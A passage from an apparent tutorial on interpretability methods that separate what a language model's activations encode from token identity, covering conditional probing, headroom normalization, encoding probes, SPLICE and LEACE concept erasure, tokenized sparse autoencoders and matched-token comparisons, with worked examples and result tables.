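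| Similar in both | Similar in both | The probe gives no evidence that training produced the feature |

The second row is the clearest sign of over-control, and a researcher looking only at the trained network's residual would report that the feature was absent. Random and trained activations vary by different amounts within a token, so the same feature can be easier to detect in one network than in the other. Planting the same feature in both networks shows whether a probe at chance means the same thing in each.

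## How can token information be accounted for without discarding the overlap?

Researchers can account for token information without discarding the overlap by leaving the activation unchanged and using the token elsewhere, for example as an extra input to the probe. They can then measure the overlap and report its size. A probe's scores can't show how much of the overlap the network learned, but predicting activations from features, or comparing occurrences of the same token, can sometimes help determine this.

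### Giving the token to the probe

Researchers often train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, such as static word vectors, and compare the scores. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that this comparison can miss information the baseline lacks. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. The baseline would score higher because most words have one usual part of speech, and the representation would look uninformative.

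Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes and takes the difference:

gain = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is the baseline vector, φ(X) is the activation for the text X, square brackets join two vectors end to end, and Perf is performance on new data. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. The activation then only has to add information that the baseline lacks.

The table applies this to the three-token finance example, with token identity as the baseline. Activation a tracks the passage and activation b tracks only the word.

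| R² for predicting f | Activation a | Activation b |
|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| Activation alone | 0.500 | 0.128 |
| Both together | 0.636 | 0.427 |
| Unique to the activation | 0.209 | 0 |
| Unique to the token | 0.136 | 0.299 |
| Shared | 0.291 | 0.128 |

With separate probes, the activation a scores only 0.073 higher than the token. The conditional gain is 0.209, the same as the residualized activation's score on the raw label, but the table also shows the shared 0.291.

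However, the scores don't determine where the shared part comes from. An activation that stores the differences between words 14.6 times as strongly as a does, but is otherwise the same, also scores 0.500 alone and 0.636 with the token, so it has the same column in the table as a. The shared part can also be negative. When we added unrelated offsets for each word to a, its own score fell to 0.10. Its conditional gain is still 0.209, because the probe can use the token to cancel the offsets, so the shared part is −0.109.

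Conditional probing has a clearer advantage with nonlinear probes. As we saw earlier, a nonlinear probe on the residual can reach 69% accuracy just by detecting whether the word is "loan" or "river". A conditional baseline is given the word and is right 90% of the time, so detecting the word from the activation adds nothing.

#### Part of speech by layer

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to ask whether networks lose grammatical information in their later layers. Their baseline was each network's own embedding layer, which ignores context. They measured performance in bits, meaning the reduction in a linear probe's log loss. ELMo has two layers that use context:

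| Bits beyond the embedding layer | Separate probes, layers 1 and 2 | Conditional probing, layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 and 0.16 | 0.22 and 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 and 0.81 | 1.00 and 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 and 0.13 | 0.17 and 0.13 |

Conditional probing halved the gap between the layers for part of speech and narrowed it for grammatical relations. The pattern was similar in RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers. With separate probes, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but only the part already available in the embeddings did. The information that RoBERTa added to its embeddings lasted much deeper. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

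An embedding is a weaker control than a one-hot token code. A linear probe can't learn a separate answer for every word from a vector of several hundred numbers, so it may miss some words' usual part of speech. If a later layer makes that information easier to read, the conditional gain will include it, even though it doesn't depend on context. A one-hot code would prevent this, but the probe would then need coefficients for every token, including rare ones.

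The gain also depends on the kind of probe, because Hewitt and colleagues define information by what a chosen family of probes can extract.

### How much was there to gain?

A gain of 0.209 is hard to judge without knowing the largest possible gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, defines two reference points for a property T. The floor is the best possible R² from restricted information O, such as the token, and the ceiling is the best possible R² from the full input I:

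floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. When O is the token, the floor is η². We normalize a probe's score by subtracting the floor and dividing by the headroom. A conditional version applies the same normalization to the score of a probe that receives both O and the activation.

If the passage fully determines the finance label, the ceiling is 1 and the headroom is 0.573. The conditional gain for the activation a is 36% of that headroom. This equals the R² we got by residualizing both the label and the activation, because the conditional score is the partial R² whenever the ceiling is 1. Without the token as an input, a recovers only 13% of the headroom, because it is a noisier measure than the token of how financial each word usually is. Garg proves that, with ideal probes and unlimited data, the unconditional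 score can understate but not overstate what the activation adds.

Headroom is small if O nearly determines the property, or if even the full input contains little information about it. Garg shows why this matters with small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of one effect. The model's inputs are each study's estimate and its sampling variance. The true effect also varies between studies, and the model has to infer the amount of this variation, called the heterogeneity, from how much the estimates differ. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both sources of variation, and the floor used the sampling variances alone.

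Garg then tested the model on studies with much more sampling noise, which makes the heterogeneity harder to infer. With linear probes throughout, the results were:

| | Data like the training data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Conditional gain as a share of headroom | 0.95 | 0.95 |

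The conditional gain roughly halves, but so does the headroom. Most of the drop therefore comes from the data containing less to find, so it is weak evidence that the representation degraded. The same caution applies when comparing residualized scores between corpora, since η² may differ.

The 0.95 depends on an estimated ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the normalized score too high. Because Garg generated the data, the ceiling could be computed exactly, and it was 0.82 on the original data. Measured against the exact ceilings, the best probes recovered 78% of the headroom before the shift and 82% after it. A stable score also doesn't mean the model coped well with the noisier data. The largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold, and it went from 3% above the error of an ideal estimator that knows the heterogeneity to about twice that estimator's error.

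#### Four published probes

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known probing results from simple descriptions of the input, without a language model. For names, statements and conversations, the descriptions were counts of short runs of letters or words. The ceiling is exactly 1 for Othello, because the moves determine the board. Garg set it to 1 for the others too, which can only lower a positive score.

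| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location within New York City, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
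| Age of the user, Llama-2-Chat (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The spelling of place names alone gives an R² of 0.61, more than Barenholtz got from static embeddings. Llama-2 still does much better than spelling on places around the world. On places in New York City it does only slightly better, probably because many of the names contain boroughs or street numbers.

In Othello, players place discs and flip their opponent's. The floor is a baseline that uses who placed each disc, without accounting for the flips. A linear probe that predicts whether discs are black or white does worse than this floor, and adding the network's activations to the disc placements changes accuracy by a negligible −0.001. The same kind of probe is almost perfect when the labels are relative to the player about to move, so the network represents the effect of the flips.

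For the truth of statements, the text-only floor was near chance within most datasets but reached 0.97 to 0.99 on number comparisons, where the wording reveals the answer. A probe's success on a dataset it wasn't trained on is much better evidence that it uses more than the wording. A text classifier trained on number comparisons fell to chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

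Normalization is unreliable for the probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Role-playing models wrote the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the floors are between 0.92 and 0.98, which leaves almost no headroom. A difference of a percentage point or two can therefore be a large share of the headroom, and the normalized scores range from 0.27 to −1.17. Garg notes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users.

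Headroom still attributes the overlap to the text. Suppose Llama-2 learned during training that names ending in "-ville" are often French. A classifier that learns the same pattern from the probe's training labels raises the floor, so headroom excludes Llama-2's knowledge of that pattern. A probe that only matches the floor may therefore be reading something the network learned.

### Predicting the activation instead

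An encoding probe predicts the activation from several sets of features at once, whereas the usual probe predicts features from the activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fit a ridge regression with all the sets, then drop one and refit. The increase in unexplained variance is that set's unique contribution.

The reversal helps with the overlap in the three-token example:

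| Predictors | R² for activation a | R² for activation b |
|---|---|---|
| f and token | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| f only | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Token only | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Dropping the token does not lower R² for a, because f already accounts for every difference between the words' averages, and dropping f does not lower R² for b. The activation with exaggerated differences between words had the same decoding scores as a, but it is easy to distinguish here because dropping the token lowers its R² from 0.99 to 0.50.

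Real activations won't give such a clean result for a, because they carry many other facts about each word. Dropping the token would therefore worsen the fit whether or not the network encodes f uniformly. The test for b is more robust. If f adds nothing once the regression includes the token, the activation doesn't linearly encode how f varies between occurrences of the same word.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and several versions of wav2vec 2.0, using audiobook recordings and transcripts. Their results show that a feature can be easy to decode yet account for very little of the activations. Ordinary probes on the base version of wav2vec 2.0 identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the phoneme with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity to predicting the activations. In a version trained to recognize speakers,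 removing speaker identity from the predictors left almost all the variance in the top layers unexplained, although a probe could still decode phonemes there.

They also compared lexical features, represented by fastText static embeddings, with syntactic features such as part of speech and depth in the parse tree. Dropping either set increased the unexplained variance in BERT and in wav2vec 2.0, and lexical features contributed more. They conclude that the networks encode syntax beyond what lexical features explain.

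That is true of the lexical features they used, but a stricter token control might change the result. A linear classifier could predict part of speech from the fastText vectors with only 63% accuracy, so those vectors miss much of what a word's identity reveals about its usual part of speech. The syntactic features may get credit for that missing information. A one-hot token code would leave the syntactic features with only the syntax that varies between occurrences of a word.

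Comparisons between feature sets also depend on how many dimensions each set has. When Shen and colleagues compressed the fastText vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the lexical contribution in wav2vec 2.0 fell to 57% of its original size, and with 10 dimensions it fell to 29%. They therefore put more weight on comparing the same feature set across models.

Dropping one set at a time never shows the overlap, because the remaining set still accounts for it. To measure it, we have to drop both sets together and subtract the two separate losses from the joint loss. For activation a, that gives 0.50 − 0 − 0.29 = 0.21.

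### Protecting a chosen label

SPLICE, the erasure method we met earlier, deletes a concept from the activations while protecting a label the researcher has chosen. If x is the activation, z the concept and y the label, it looks for a matrix P that satisfies two constraints:

PΣ_xz = 0

PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Σ_xz is the covariance between the activation and the concept, so the first constraint prevents any linear probe from predicting the concept. The second keeps the activation's covariance with the label unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE chooses the one that changes the activations least. LEACE has only the first constraint.

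Holstege and colleagues compared LEACE and SPLICE on biographies in which being a professor was correlated with being male. When profession and gender matched this pattern 90% of the time, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance with profession, while SPLICE kept all of it by design. Classifiers retrained with a penalty on large weights were more accurate after SPLICE than after LEACE, and the advantage grew with the correlation between profession and gender.

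They also edited Llama models, changing only the last layer. Using prompts such as "The plumber wanted that", they measured how the odds of "he" over "she" depended on two scores for each profession. One score reflected gender stereotypes, as with "plumber", and the other reflected gender in the word's actual meaning, as with "waitress". Each number in the table is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

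| | Stereotype | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the effect of meaning. But in Llama 2 7B, SPLICE considerably strengthened the effect of meaning, so a method can preserve a covariance and still change the model's behaviour.

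The constraints require some amplification. Once the activation has no covariance with the concept, all of its covariance with the label must come from the part of the label that the concept doesn't predict. For the three tokens, that part has a covariance of 0.143 with the activation, compared with the original total of 0.25, so satisfying both constraints would mean scaling that part up by a factor of 1.74. This also scales up the noise, so it can't restore the information that erasure removed.

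SPLICE offers no benefit over LEACE to an unregularized linear probe trained after the edit, because an invertible linear map turns LEACE's output into SPLICE's, and the probe can absorb that map into its weights. In experiments by Holstege and colleagues, the difference between the two methods disappeared as they reduced the penalty on the weights. It was also negligible on the full set of 28 professions, where retrained classifiers reached 81.6% accuracy after either method.

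SPLICE is therefore mainly useful for interventions on a frozen model. Even there, its accuracy on a pronoun-resolution task declined as it was applied to more layers of Llama 2 7B. It also can't protect anything when the concept is token identity, because the first constraint would probably delete the whole activation space, as with LEACE.

### Giving the token to an autoencoder

For sparse autoencoders, the problem is that common tokens take up much of the dictionary. In the GPT-2 autoencoder mentioned earlier, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that almost 70% of the features reconstruct common bigrams and 35 to 45% reconstruct single tokens (a feature can do both). They think this happens because some short n-grams appear in the training data millions of times more often than others, so an autoencoder can reduce its error most by memorizing the frequent ones.

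A tokenized autoencoder gets a lookup table with one vector for each token:

latents = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec · latents + b_dec + lookup(token)

The table is used only in the reconstruction. The encoder still receives the full activation, so a latent can respond to anything in it, including information about the token. By contrast, an autoencoder trained on residuals receives activations with the token's average subtracted.

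Tokenized autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 needed about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction quality. They also trained to the ordinary autoencoders' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. The advantage held in three layers of the larger Pythia-1.4B, although those autoencoders were undertrained.

Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each autoencoder without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. They scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

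| | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with lookup | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Vanilla | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Vanilla with lookup | 2.9 | 3.4 |

"Top-k" autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, and "vanilla" ones use a sparsity penalty. Complexity ratings rose for both, but Dooms and Wilhelm call them preliminary because the samples were small. They also report that an error kept the vanilla version from learning its lookup table, which makes the vanilla comparison harder to interpret.

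The lookup table keeps the overlap but may move it out of the dictionary. If a feature depends only on the token, such as whether a city is French, the table can reconstruct it without activating any latents, so the autoencoder is less likely to learn a latent for it. The information is still in the table, and a researcher could look for it by checking whether the vectors for French cities resemble each other. Dooms and Wilhelm recommend studying the table as well as the dictionary.

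When a feature overlaps only partly with the token, the autoencoder could split it into separate latents for exceptions. Suppose the table stores "finance" for "loan" but not for "river", and that 90% of the occurrences of "loan" and 10% of those of "river" are in financial passages. The autoencoder could then use one latent for financial passages containing "river" and another for non-financial passages containing "loan". Each would be active on only 10% of its word's occurrences, whereas a single finance latent would be active on 90% of the occurrences of "loan". The penalty on active latents therefore favours the split. This prediction is derived from the objective, and Dooms and Wilhelm don't report looking for such latents.

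Initialization also partly determines how much the table absorbs. Each entry started at half of the activation that the token produces with no context. In GPT-2, the trained entries still contained about 0.5 to 0.6 of that activation, so the dictionary had to reconstruct the rest.

### Comparing occurrences of the same token

We can avoid the overlap by using matched inputs. As in the earlier test within single tokens, we pair financial and non-financial occurrences of the same token, so η² is 0 and there is no overlap to assign. A derivation for the three-token example follows.

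In the matched sample, a probe on activation a reaches an R² of 0.50, the same as on the original data, and a probe on b scores 0. Residualization also gave b a score of 0 but lowered the score for a to 0.21. Matching can therefore rule out an effect of the word alone without lowering the score for a feature that the network encodes uniformly.

We can also subtract one activation in each pair from the other. Anything that depends only on the token cancels exactly, so we don't need to estimate token means. The average difference is 1 for activation a, which is the true strength of the encoding, and 0 for b. Calculating this average separately for each token shows whether the network encodes the property the same way for different words.

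Matching reduces coverage. If a fraction p of a token's occurrences have the property, matching can keep at most a fraction 2p or 2(1 − p) of that token's occurrences, whichever is smaller. It keeps every occurrence of "bank" but only 20% of those of "loan" and "river", or 47% overall. This raises the share of "bank" from a third of the data to 71%. For a token that has the property 99% of the time, only 2% of its occurrences remain.

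Matching on part of speech would lose even more, since Hewitt and colleagues describe words with an ambiguous part of speech as relatively rare. Houghton and colleagues, who needed words that occur in two grammatical classes, used only 78 forms for nouns and verbs. We could weight the remaining tokens to restore their original proportions, but the estimates would be noisier, and weighting can't recover tokens that occur with only one label.

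The occurrences left after matching may also be unusual. Outside finance, "loan" often describes a footballer playing temporarily for another club, so a probe may learn to separate finance from football. Matching on the preceding words as well would leave fewer pairs. Like any other control for the token, matching can also create an association between two reasons for choosing a word. For example, "sick" appears both in passages about medicine and in passages with slang, so among occurrences of "sick", passages that aren't about medicine are more likely to contain slang.

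Researchers can fill some gaps by writing the missing passages, such as one in which a museum has a painting on loan. The new text may differ from natural text in other ways, so the probe should also succeed on pairs from the corpus. But no one can write a matched pair for a property that is the same every time a token appears, such as whether Lyon is in France.
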